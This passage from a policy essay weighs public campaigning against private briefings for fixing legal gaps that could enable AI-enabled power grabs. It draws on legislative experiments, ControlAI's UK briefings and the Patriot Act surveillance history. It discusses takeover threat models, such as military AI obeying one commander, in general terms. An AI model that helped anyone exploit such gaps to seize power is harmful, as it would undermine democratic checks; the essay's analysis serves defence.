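In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the AI policy writer Leicht extends the case against publicity from particular bills to campaigning in general. He urges people who worry about AI safety not to create a mass movement, because a movement needs simple demands that last for years, while useful AI policy changes with the technology. Campaigners who had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see how many people die on the roads, but no comparable number shows whether AI is becoming less dangerous. Leicht expects a safety movement to drift towards causes with more popular appeal, such as jobs, inequality and dislike of technology companies.

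Leicht also thinks a movement would damage the support that already exists. Politicians pay attention to a few thousand callers because they assume many more people feel the same way. If opponents can show that a few wealthy funders organised the callers, politicians will discount those calls, and perhaps spontaneous ones too. Experts would suffer as well, because officials would associate them with the movement's worst excesses. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates if people see the two groups as clearly separate, but he doubts anyone would see them that way when they share funders.

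Leicht objects to a broad movement that funders create on purpose, but he does not argue for keeping the public ignorant. He believes that genuine popular opposition helped persuade 99 senators to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, which counts in favour of the weak thesis about public awareness. He also recommends organisations with narrow constituencies, such as Encode, a youth group that has made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material.

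Some of his objections apply less to power grabs than to AI safety as a whole. The demand that nobody should be able to use AI to seize a country is easy to understand and would not go out of date with the next model, even if the technical rules did. But a movement with that demand would be tempted, particularly at rallies, to name the person it wanted to stop, and Davidson advises against pointing at individuals.

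Advocates of a movement reply that they would be organising concern that already exists. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites polls from 2023 and 2024 in which 77 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly. It recommends that campaigners guide this distrust without telling people what to think. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It also quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who thinks the public mood reflects a belief that billionaire AI executives have escaped democratic control. If he is right, many people are already worried about something close to a power grab. However, the article also links this mood to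 online enthusiasm for young men who attack chief executives, which is the kind of association Leicht fears.

Agreeing on a common aim would still be difficult. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, communities that oppose data centres and researchers who write about the singularity. It reports a suggestion that such groups could find a shared goal if they met regularly, but also widespread doubt that they would.

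Another objection to leaving the subject to insiders is that citizens have a claim to know about threats to their constitution. Experts also have not shown that they can get the necessary laws passed on their own. Leicht could accept both points and still think that a manufactured movement is a poor way to inform people, but someone who wants to keep the public from knowing that the threat exists would find them harder to answer.

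### Experiments on informing legislators

Private briefings fail if officials listen but do nothing. The best evidence that they respond comes from an experiment Zelizer ran in an unnamed Southern state legislature, where he worked for a caucus of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators.

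*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment in which Zelizer briefed legislators one-to-one on veterans' bills chosen at random, presenting nonpartisan, technical research. This let him compare legislators' support for the bills he had briefed them on with their support for the others. On average, the briefings raised the rate of cosponsorship, which means publicly adding one's name to a bill, by 60 per cent. A legislator who would have cosponsored 10 of 100 bills without briefings would cosponsor 16 with them.

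Zelizer's briefings were mostly favourable, but for one bill they described a drafting flaw he had found. Legislators who heard about the flaw were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This is the part of the experiment closest to a briefing about an institutional weakness, because an expert privately explained a defect in a legal text to legislators. However, the result comes from only one bill, and rejecting a faulty proposal takes less effort than repairing an existing law.

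Zelizer found that the information persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who weren't, so it increased polarisation. In another of the three studies in his dissertation, group discussion appeared to reduce the partisan divide over bills. If that holds for AI, an expert should brief members of both parties in the same room, which would also create common knowledge among them.

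Zelizer's dissertation also found that legislators take many more of their positions from trusted colleagues than earlier research had suggested. Legislators who received both a briefing and a cue from a colleague were more supportive than the separate effects would predict. An expert may therefore not need to brief a whole legislature. A few respected members who understand the problem could win the support of many others, including some who never learn the details.

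Who delivers the message also matters. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments from 2016 to 2018 in two state legislatures, in which a nonpartisan member of the legislative staff influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. This supports building technical expertise inside legislatures, as Davidson and colleagues want, and suggests that a campaign group's private briefings may work less well than Zelizer's did.

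Public pressure works only if legislators notice what the public thinks. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote*, ran a field experiment that gave legislators their constituents' opinions directly. Outside an experiment, legislators may not seek this information. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found in a field experiment that most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion, and he concludes that they misperceive it as a result. Public awareness of power grabs could therefore grow for some time without legislators noticing, unless voters contact them or somebody shows them opinion data.

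These experiments concern routine policy, and there are several reasons to doubt that the results would apply to limits on the powerful. Almost nobody lobbies against help for veterans, but a rule about who can command military AI takes power from a president, a defence ministry or a large company, each of which can send its own experts to contradict the briefing. Cosponsoring a veterans' bill also carries little political risk, while voting to restrain a president of one's own party could end a legislator's career. And if information mostly persuades people who are already sympathetic, it will have the least effect on legislators who expect their side to benefit from the gap in the law.

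Zelizer also did not test secrecy, since his bills were on the public agenda and his research contained nothing dangerous. He showed that a private conversation can change a legislator's position, but a public one might have done so as well. The experiment supports briefings but doesn't show whether the briefer should keep the same information from everyone else.

### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

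The largest recent effort to brief legislators about advanced AI comes from ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. ControlAI is concerned about human extinction rather than a person seizing power, but its advisers also had to explain a strange and unfamiliar danger to busy politicians. Most of what is known about the results comes from ControlAI and its allies.

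The adviser who leads this work, leticiagarcia (2025), described the first 70 or so meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. Members of Parliament typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituents' problems, so their offices could rarely research AI. Parliamentarians valued being able to ask "silly questions", which is easier in private because few politicians want to reveal in a televised hearing that they do not know how a chatbot works.

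García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. Of the people briefed, 42 per cent were members of the House of Commons, 35 per cent were members of the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed a statement that cites experts' warnings of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Staff and members who saw an early version had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

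She reports that the first supporters were the hardest to win. After about 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange, which fits Zelizer's finding about cues from trusted peers. But by then constituents were also writing to their representatives and AI was becoming more visible in everyday life, so the growth in support can't be credited to the briefings alone.

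ControlAI is one of the most successful practitioners of private briefing, but it evidently does not think that is enough. Although its meetings were private, García Martínez writes that the aim was to build common knowledge of the risk and to get parliamentarians to take a public stance. The organisation also pays for videos aimed at a mass audience, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, spoke of a "massive awareness gap with the public". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

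The meetings may not have caused the signatures. Politicians who accept an invitation to discuss AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore it, and ControlAI had no comparison group. A later assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), counted 125 signatories by May 2026. About 48.5 per cent of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. The assessment is by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

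lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and concludes that it recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of them, with only about three staff working on it directly. The comparison depends on how one counts. Of ControlAI's 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, and only about half of those were in the House of Commons. That is fewer than 50 members of the Commons in 16 months. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, gathered 87 in about 12. It used public pressure, and it started with a sympathetic press and a cause that many voters already supported.

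The same comparison includes Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which got around 200,000 people to write to their representatives about climate change. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign began. Friends of the Earth had far more staff than ControlAI, and its subject was much better known. Still, the Big Ask is the clearest case in this set of a campaign that won a new kind of law, and it relied on mass participation.

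ControlAI's supporters have begun to propose legislation. lgonza reports that in March 2026 a cross-party group tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by May. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a separate bill that ControlAI drafted and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, but notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

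The briefings mostly reached parliamentarians who were not ministers, while companies were talking to the government. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Anyone who tries to repair a law through private conversations has to expect opponents to do the same, often with the people who control the parliamentary timetable. Publicity is one of the few ways a small group can counter that access.

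### Publishing the threat but not the details

The arguments so far allow a mixed position. Experts would tell the public what kind of power grab they fear and what rule would help prevent it, but would describe the exact gap in current law only to the people drafting the fix. A public report might say that no single person should command enough military AI to overthrow a government, and that orders above a certain scale should need approval from several officials. A confidential memo to the drafters would explain which existing provisions someone could combine to avoid such a requirement.

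This gives each side most of what it wants. Voters can judge whether the proposed rule is worth having, and constitutional lawyers and engineers can criticise it in the open. Officers learn what sort of order they should refuse. A would-be usurper could already have guessed that people are worried about him, and he does not see the analysis of the weakness. This approach also fits Hadshar's advice to favour work that is hard to misuse.

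The public message can differ from the private one. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits ControlAI's blunt warning with persuading parliamentarians but argues that it is the wrong way to get voters to write letters and sign petitions. It recommends starting with what people already care about. For power grabs, that might mean telling voters that nobody should be able to put the army's machines under one person's control, and saving the statutory analysis for committee staff.

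Details are easier to keep secret among a few people than among many. If each person who knows about a gap has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others, a group of ten has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret for one year and a 60 per cent chance for five. A group of 200 would have only a 13 per cent chance of keeping it for one year. The 1 per cent figure is a guess, but any similar figure would support the point Kerckhoffs made about code books. A drafting team can therefore be given a detailed briefing for a limited time, but a whole legislature could not keep one secret for long.

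Davidson has proposed a similar middle course for access to AI itself, between keeping a dangerous capability to a few insiders and releasing it to everybody. He told 80,000 Hours that a company could give its best AI for political strategy to 100 of its employees, 100 members of each party in Congress, and people in the executive, the intelligence services and the judiciary. That might be enough to preserve checks and balances. He would give systems that are good at hacking to a different set of defenders, including the armed forces and several teams within the company, and would fully restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities.

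Access to an AI system is easier to control than knowledge of a legal gap, which can't be taken back once shared. A company can record how each legislator uses the system and withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. It may therefore be reasonable to give hundreds of people access to the system but tell only a handful the details of a weakness. The two proposals could also work together. If legislators from both parties had AI that was good at legal and political strategy, they could search for gaps themselves and depend less on whichever outside expert chose to brief them.

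The useful principle in Davidson's proposal is that the recipients should be able to check one another. Briefing only the governing party would give it an advantage over everyone else, so the drafting team should include members of the opposition. Judges are harder to include. They can learn in general terms how military AI works, but they usually may not discuss a pending case in private with one side, and they can rule on a gap in the law only when somebody brings a case about it. Courts therefore repair gaps in public almost from the start, so the mixed position works mainly for legislation.

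Publishing a bill can reveal the legal gap it is meant to close before the new law takes effect. Drafters could reduce this risk by writing a broad rule that closes several gaps at once, so that readers cannot easily tell which one prompted it. They could also wait to publish the text until they have the votes to pass it quickly. A hurried bill gets less scrutiny, though, and legislators who have not seen the private memo about the gap would have to trust that the danger is real.

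That trust is the hardest thing to earn under the mixed position. An expert who says the constitution has a serious flaw but only a few people may know what it is will sound to many voters like a crank or someone with a hidden agenda. Publishing the remedy helps, because people can often support a sensible rule without knowing which gap it closes. But if the government refuses to adopt it, the expert cannot prove in public that the refusal is dangerous without revealing the flaw.

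## What legislators and courts could do before and after a secret became public

In 2011, US senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado knew from serving on the Senate Intelligence Committee that the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law to allow far more than most readers would guess from its text. Secrecy rules prevented them from telling the public what the interpretation was, but a leak revealed it two years later. Congress and the courts therefore dealt with the same law both when few people understood it and when anybody could, which makes the case a useful test of what publicity adds. It concerns surveillance, not a seizure of power, but it began with an institutional weakness, an ambiguous word that let officials escape a limit on what they could do.

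### A secret reading of the word "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) seek a court order for "any tangible things", such as business records, for a terrorism investigation. In March 2006, Congress added an apparent restriction by requiring applications to give reasonable grounds to believe that the things were relevant to an authorised investigation.

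Two months later, government lawyers argued that the calling records of entire telephone companies passed this test. They made the argument to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on requests for intelligence surveillance. They said the complete set of records was relevant because the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, could find terrorists' calls among billions of others only by using it to trace who had called whom. On 24 May 2006, Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request in a ten-page order, without an opinion explaining why the law allowed it. The government then returned to the court about every ninety days to renew the programme.

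Each day, the companies sent the NSA records of which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, but not of what anyone had said. Most of the calls were between people in the United States. The NSA could normally keep a record for five years. Analysts could start a search only from a number they had reason to link to terrorism, but they could then follow its contacts for up to three steps. If every number had been in touch with 100 others, with no overlap, one search would have covered about a million numbers.

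Congress spent 2005 and early 2006 debating how far to limit Section 215. Executive branch lawyers were secretly preparing to use the same provision as the legal basis for the telephone programme. The plan never came up in the public debate, so most legislators voted for the word "relevant" without knowing how the government meant to use it.

### What Congress knew before the leak

The executive branch briefed the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses of Congress on the programme and gave them the court's first order and the government's application. Other members got much less. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010, and again in 2011, officials wrote a short paper that members could read in a secure room for a limited time. Members could not copy it, take their notes away, or discuss it with most of their staff or with outside experts. The paper disclosed that the orders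 covered substantially all the calls that certain companies handled, but it contained no legal analysis. In 2011, the Senate committee offered the paper to every senator, but the House committee did not offer it to every representative.

This private briefing was much less informative than Zelizer's. A member who went to the secure room learned that a large programme existed and why the government valued it, but not why anyone might think it unlawful.

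On 26 May 2011, the day Congress was due to renew Section 215 for four years, Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the law. "It's almost as if there are two Patriot Acts," he said in a speech his office published as *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011). He accepted that agencies had to keep secret how they collected intelligence, but he thought the government's view of what the law allows should always be public. Some officials replied that publishing this view would help adversaries work out what the agencies could do. Wyden answered that by the same logic, Congress should have hidden its 1978 surveillance law from the KGB.

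Wyden and Udall, with two other senators, proposed an amendment to address the secrecy itself. It would have required the Attorney General to publish the official interpretation of the Patriot Act without describing any particular programme, as Wyden's office explained in *Amendment Requires Government to End Practice of Secretly Interpreting Law* (2011). Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, met the sponsors the night before the vote. In the exchange printed in the Congressional Record as *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011), she called their point serious and important and offered them committee hearings. The majority leader, Harry Reid, promised to seek a floor vote by the end of September if the hearings did not satisfy them. Wyden withdrew the amendment, and Congress passed the renewal.

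Careful readers could learn a good deal from the warnings. Two days before the vote, emptywheel's *Wyden and Udall Want Obama to Admit to Secret Collection Program* (2011), a post on a national security blog, pointed out that the amendment mentioned a secret report that the intelligence committees had received in February. The post inferred that the government was running a collection programme on a strained reading of the Patriot Act. During the exchange in the Senate, Jeff Merkley of Oregon singled out the rule that records be relevant to an investigation, and asked what happened when somebody interpreted it in secret. A voter would still have struggled to find anything to object to in these clues, though a foreign intelligence service could have learned something from them.

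Wyden and Udall's experience is some evidence against publishing a threat while withholding the details, because they ran some of the risk of disclosure and got little of the benefit. But their warning was vaguer than that approach requires. They could not tell people that the government might be collecting everybody's phone records, which voters would have understood without any analysis of the statute.

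The two senators tried again in March 2012 with a letter to Attorney General Eric Holder. They disputed the claim that the secret operation was crucial to national security, Common Dreams (2012) reported. A Justice Department official had recently told a judge that disclosing anything about the programme could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued for information about secret interpretations of the Patriot Act, according to the archived collection *Secret Law*. The department was asking the judge to dismiss both cases, and the telephone programme continued.

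### The leak and the repair

On 5 June 2013, The Guardian published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. According to the ACLU, the order required Verizon Business Network Services to hand over its customers' call records on an ongoing basis. Seven weeks later, the House of Representatives voted on an amendment from Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, that would have ended funding for bulk collection under Section 215. It failed by 205 votes to 217 and would have passed if seven members had switched sides. Two years earlier, Wyden and Udall had failed to get a vote on a proposal that called only for publication.

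Legislators could now also question witnesses in public. In February 2014, the chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board testified to the House Judiciary Committee about the telephone programme and the secret court (*Recommendations to Reform Foreign Intelligence Programs*, 2014). His board, an independent agency within the executive branch, had just published a comprehensive report on both. Members who previously had only a short paper to read in a locked room could share this report with their staff or any law professor.

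Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The Senate voted on 2 June, the day after Section 215 expired and almost two years after the leak. The act closed the gap that government lawyers had used in 2006 by requiring the government to request records with a specific selection term, such as a particular person or account, so it could no longer demand everybody's. The House committee wrote in its report, quoted by emptywheel, that the change would restore "meaningful limits" to the relevance requirement.

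### Who can sue over a secret

The committee's report also cited a recent court ruling that the leak had made possible. Anyone who sues in a US federal court must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury of their own. This is hard when a programme is secret, because the people it affects do not know it has affected them.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 2013, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, a separate law on intercepting foreigners' communications. The plaintiffs worked with people abroad whom the government was likely to monitor, and some had paid for precautions such as travelling to meet contacts in person. The Court held that they had no standing to sue. They could not show that the government was monitoring them or was certain to do so soon, and they could not create an injury by spending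 money to avoid a danger they had not proved. A later court, quoted in emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (2015), said their case rested on a "speculative chain of possibilities". The Supreme Court did not decide whether the surveillance was lawful.

The Verizon order became public less than four months later. The ACLU, a customer of the company named in the order, sued within days. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, found that these plaintiffs "need not speculate" about whether the government had their records. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, was the lead defendant in both cases, but the plaintiffs in the second had a document that proved their injury.

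The appeals court also held that Congress had not barred judges from reviewing the programme and that the government had failed to show that bulk records were relevant to an authorised investigation. The Congressional Research Service describes both holdings in *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection*. The judges did not decide whether the programme was constitutional, according to Justia's summary of *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). They also declined to stop it immediately. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority*, attributes this to the fact that Section 215 was due to expire in less than four weeks.

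Proof of injury gave the plaintiffs a hearing but did not guarantee that they would win. In December 2013, after the leaked order became public, a trial judge had ruled for the government, partly because he thought Congress had adopted the government's interpretation of Section 215 by extending it twice while the programme was running. Courts often presume that legislators who re-enact a law know how judges have read it. But many members of Congress had not been allowed to read the secret court's orders, and when they voted, no judge had written an opinion explaining how the programme fitted the statute.

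The Second Circuit rejected the argument, but it shows a drawback of private briefings that their advocates tend to overlook. The briefings had not gotten the weakness fixed, and for a while they also helped the government defend it in court. Officials could claim that Congress had known and consented, and outsiders could not check how much its members had understood.

### Judges who heard only one side

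The government at first collected the telephone records on the president's authority alone, and from May 2006 with the approval of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court's members are ordinary federal judges, who can refuse an application, demand changes, attach conditions and hold a company in contempt. Much of Judge Howard's order consisted of rules for handling the records. But in most cases the government is the only party before the court, so nobody has the job of arguing against it.

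The 2006 application left out three legal problems that an opposing lawyer would probably have raised at once. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act forbids telephone companies to give customers' records to the government except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order is not one of them. Section 215 makes records available to the FBI, but the application did not discuss why they should go to the NSA. Nor did it discuss whether the court could order a company to hand over records that did not exist yet. The government itself drew the court's attention to the privacy act in late 2008, after more than two years of collection under the court's orders, and the court ruled in the government's favour. The judges did not explain why bulk collection satisfied the word "relevant" until August 2013, when the public already knew about the collection.

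Companies could object to orders, but they were poorly placed to speak for their customers because they could not tell them about the orders. One communications provider resisted a directive under a related 2007 law but lost in the secret court and on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

Some judges nevertheless ruled against the government on secret evidence. *Secret Law* reports that in 2012 the Director of National Intelligence's office let Wyden reveal that the court had at least once found some collection unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. This counts against the strong thesis, because judges enforced a limit that voters did not know anyone had crossed. But it also shows how much secret enforcement depends on the government, which supplies the facts and decides when the public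 may learn the result.

The USA FREEDOM Act let outside advocates challenge the government's case in the secret surveillance court. The court must keep a list of at least five advocates who can obtain security clearance, and must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judges decide that the case does not need one. The advocate can argue for privacy and explain unfamiliar technology, but advises the court and does not represent the people under surveillance. The act also requires the government to review the court's important opinions and publish as much of them as it can.

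A committee drafting rules for military AI could copy the court's use of outside advocates to examine a weakness critically without publishing it. A cleared lawyer might be told to argue that a proposed rule leaves a gap, while the drafters argue that it does not. However, Congress created the court's advocates only after the leak, even though some members had known for years that the court heard only one side.

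### A deadline as well as a scandal

Because Section 215 had an expiry date, Congress would have had to vote on it in 2015 even if Snowden had leaked nothing. The earlier votes help to partly separate the effect of the expiry date from the effect of the leak.

| Year | Did the public know of the programme? | Was Section 215 about to expire? | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | No | Yes | Extended it for a year |
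| 2011 | No | Yes | Extended it for four years |
| 2013 | Yes | No | Narrowly rejected the Amash amendment |
| 2015 | Yes | Yes | Banned bulk collection |

Congress changed the law only when it faced both a deadline and publicity. It had twice extended the law unchanged when a deadline came without publicity, and a reform narrowly failed after the programme became public but before the next deadline. Four decisions can't prove that both were necessary, especially as much else had changed by 2015. The attacks of 2001 were further in the past, and the Second Circuit had ruled against the programme. Part of that ruling's effect was also due to publicity, because the plaintiffs could not have shown standing without the leaked order.

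The telephone programme may also have been unusually easy to give up. The NSA ended a similar programme for internet records in 2011, without public pressure, after deciding that it was of limited value. Wyden and Udall later said that they had spent much of that year privately pressing officials for evidence that it worked. This is the best example in the episode for advocates of private briefing. But the NSA stopped by choice and the law did not change, so nothing prevented another agency from relying on the same kind of argument.

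Publicity was not especially fast, either. Three and a half years passed between the first briefing paper for Congress and the leak, and almost two more between the leak and the reform, which is long enough for a would-be usurper to do a great deal.

### Section 702 after thirteen years of publicity

Snowden's documents also exposed surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has proved much harder to change. The section, enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American writes to one of these people, the government may collect the message, and the FBI can later search the collection for that American's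 messages without a warrant.

Critics have sought a warrant requirement for years, but Congress has never enacted one. In 2024 it wrote the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches for Americans into law. The number of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. In March 2026, the secret court objected to software filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired and The New York Times. If the FBI did not count the use of these filters as searches, its published totals are too low.

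Several differences from Section 215 could explain the weaker result. Presidents have fought harder to keep Section 702 because the government credits it with more than 60 per cent of the material in the president's daily intelligence briefing. Congress also openly authorised this kind of surveillance, and the statute permits much of what critics dislike about Section 702. For the telephone programme, government lawyers had to stretch the word "relevant", and a court could rule that they had stretched it too far. Finally, the leaks about Section 702 did not include a document that gave every customer of a named company proof of injury.

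Some criminal defendants do get such proof, because the government has to notify them when it uses evidence from this surveillance against them. In one such prosecution, in February 2025, a trial judge became the first to hold that certain searches for Americans require a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case then returned to the Second Circuit.

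Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, and the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that most changes to the law have come with renewals. In 2026, however, Congress failed to renew it. The Banner and Backbone newsletter's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House voted 235 to 191 in April to extend the law until 2029, but a Senate vote to take up the bill failed 47 to 52. On 11 June, the House also rejected a short extension, 198 to 218, and the law lapsed the next day.

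*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for the law collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official it describes as a loyalist, as acting Director of National Intelligence. The immediate cause was this appointment rather than a new disclosure about surveillance. Democrats who had tolerated the power for years would not renew it with Pulte in charge. This is closer to the concern about AI-enabled power grabs than the 2013 debate was, because the legislators were asking who would control a powerful tool and whether he would serve the president personally. But their resistance weakened once the Senate had confirmed a different director, and by November the leading Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived.

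The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because existing authorisations remain valid until they expire, and the secret court had approved another year of collection on 17 March 2026. In early December, Congress still had not renewed the law. Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, but more than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate and vote. If Congress does nothing before 17 March 2027, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target.

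The opinion in which the court criticised the FBI's filters has stayed secret. The law gave the government until 13 September to publish it or a summary of its legal conclusions. In October, Wyden and Adam Schiff of California accused the administration of trying to get Section 702 renewed while "keeping Congress and the public in the dark". Wyden had made a similar complaint in 2011, but this time journalists had already reported the main findings, so legislators at least knew which document to demand.

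### The Church Committee

Wyden had older cases to support his warning in 2011. The 1947 law that created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) denied it internal security functions, but a small group of CIA officials decided that gaps in the law let them monitor Americans. They built files on more than 10,000 people. The journalist Seymour Hersh exposed the programme in December 1974, and the Senate set up the Church Committee, chaired by Frank Church. It investigated for nearly two years and published fourteen reports. Presidents then issued orders limiting the CIA, and each house of Congress created a permanent intelligence committee.

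The inquiry also covered Project SHAMROCK, under which the NSA and its predecessor had read telegrams entering and leaving the United States since the 1940s, sometimes as many as 150,000 a month. The Ford administration briefed senators on it privately but argued that telling the public would be dangerous. The senators disclosed it anyway in November 1975 because they thought a law to govern the NSA needed public support. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act almost three years later.

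These senators had a private briefing, the power to investigate and a wish to legislate, but they still judged that they could not get a law passed without the public. Nobody can know whether they were right. Wyden also had a reason to choose examples in which secrecy ended badly. Every secret he described eventually came out, and a weakness that officials repaired quietly would be much less likely to appear in a senator's speech or a history book. The reform was incomplete, since the 1978 act created the secret court that approved bulk collection of telephone records in 2006.

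### Secret practices and hypothetical weaknesses

In all of these cases, publicity exposed something the government was already doing. A researcher who publishes a gap in the law on military AI may be describing something that nobody has done. Davidson's example is military robots that obey only the commander-in-chief. If the government had secretly programmed robots this way and punished an officer for objecting, a leaked order might help the officer bring a case. If nobody has programmed such robots, nobody has been injured, and a federal court would dismiss the case without deciding whether the law allows them. Members of Congress also usually can't sue merely because a law weakens Congress.

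In the United States, publishing a hypothetical weakness in the law may persuade legislators to fix it, but it does not allow the courts to do so. Some other countries let courts act earlier. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a statute that has not yet harmed anyone, so an article about a legal gap could lead to a ruling before anyone exploits it.

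A hypothetical weakness is also harder to explain to voters. In 2013, a member of Congress could tell constituents that the government had their telephone records. A member who wants to restrict the command of robots the army has not bought has to ask them to worry about something that might happen.

Exposing a secret programme also carries different risks from publicising an unused gap. Officials who run the programme learn nothing new about it from a leak, although the people they are watching might, but an article about the gap could give someone the idea of exploiting it. The history of Section 215 is therefore a stronger argument for exposing illegitimate practices that have already begun than for publicising gaps that nobody has exploited. It also supports the whistleblower protection that Davidson and colleagues want.

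The amendment that Wyden and Udall withdrew in 2011 suggests a rule that legislators could adopt without publishing any weakness. The amendment would have made the government publish what it thought the Patriot Act allowed, while keeping its operations secret. A similar duty could cover how the government interprets the laws on who commands military AI and how officials may use government systems. If executive branch lawyers decided that the president alone could control such a system, Congress would learn of that decision from the government rather than from an illegal leak.

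## Whether the people briefed may be the threat

A duty to publish legal interpretations would still leave the executive branch to report on itself. Private briefings have a similar problem, because they depend on knowing who the defenders and attackers are. Swire thought secrecy suited a military base partly because its commander knows who is on his side. Nobody can be so sure who is on which side in an AI-enabled power grab. Heads of state, generals and AI executives could act quickly on a warning about an institutional weakness, but they are also the people most likely to exploit one.

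Coordinated disclosure of software flaws mostly avoids this problem, because the developer who receives the report rarely wants to exploit the flaw against its own users. A lawyer who finds that a statute fails to limit the president's control of military AI cannot assume that the White House is as safe to tell, since the president is the person the statute was meant to restrain.

Choosing recipients of good character would help only a little. Davidson and colleagues point out that people might seize power for personal glory, for an ideology, or because they believe that failing to do so would lead to a global catastrophe or extreme misuse of AI. An honest official could come to hold that last belief later, perhaps after a persuasive briefing on how badly AI could go wrong. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that some leaders might contemplate seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity,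 and a memo about an unrepaired gap in the law could reveal one.

### Who decides who is warned

US intelligence law has long provided for warning a few legislators in private, and the president decides when to do so. He must normally tell the intelligence committees of both houses about a covert action, a secret operation meant to influence events abroad, before it starts. But if he determines that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests require it, he may limit the notice to eight members of Congress. This group, known as the Gang of Eight, consists of the leaders of both parties in each house and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

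Congress created this procedure in 1980 so that more people would know. President Carter had told neither committee in advance about a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, which failed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could notify a smaller group so that at least somebody responsible for oversight would know.

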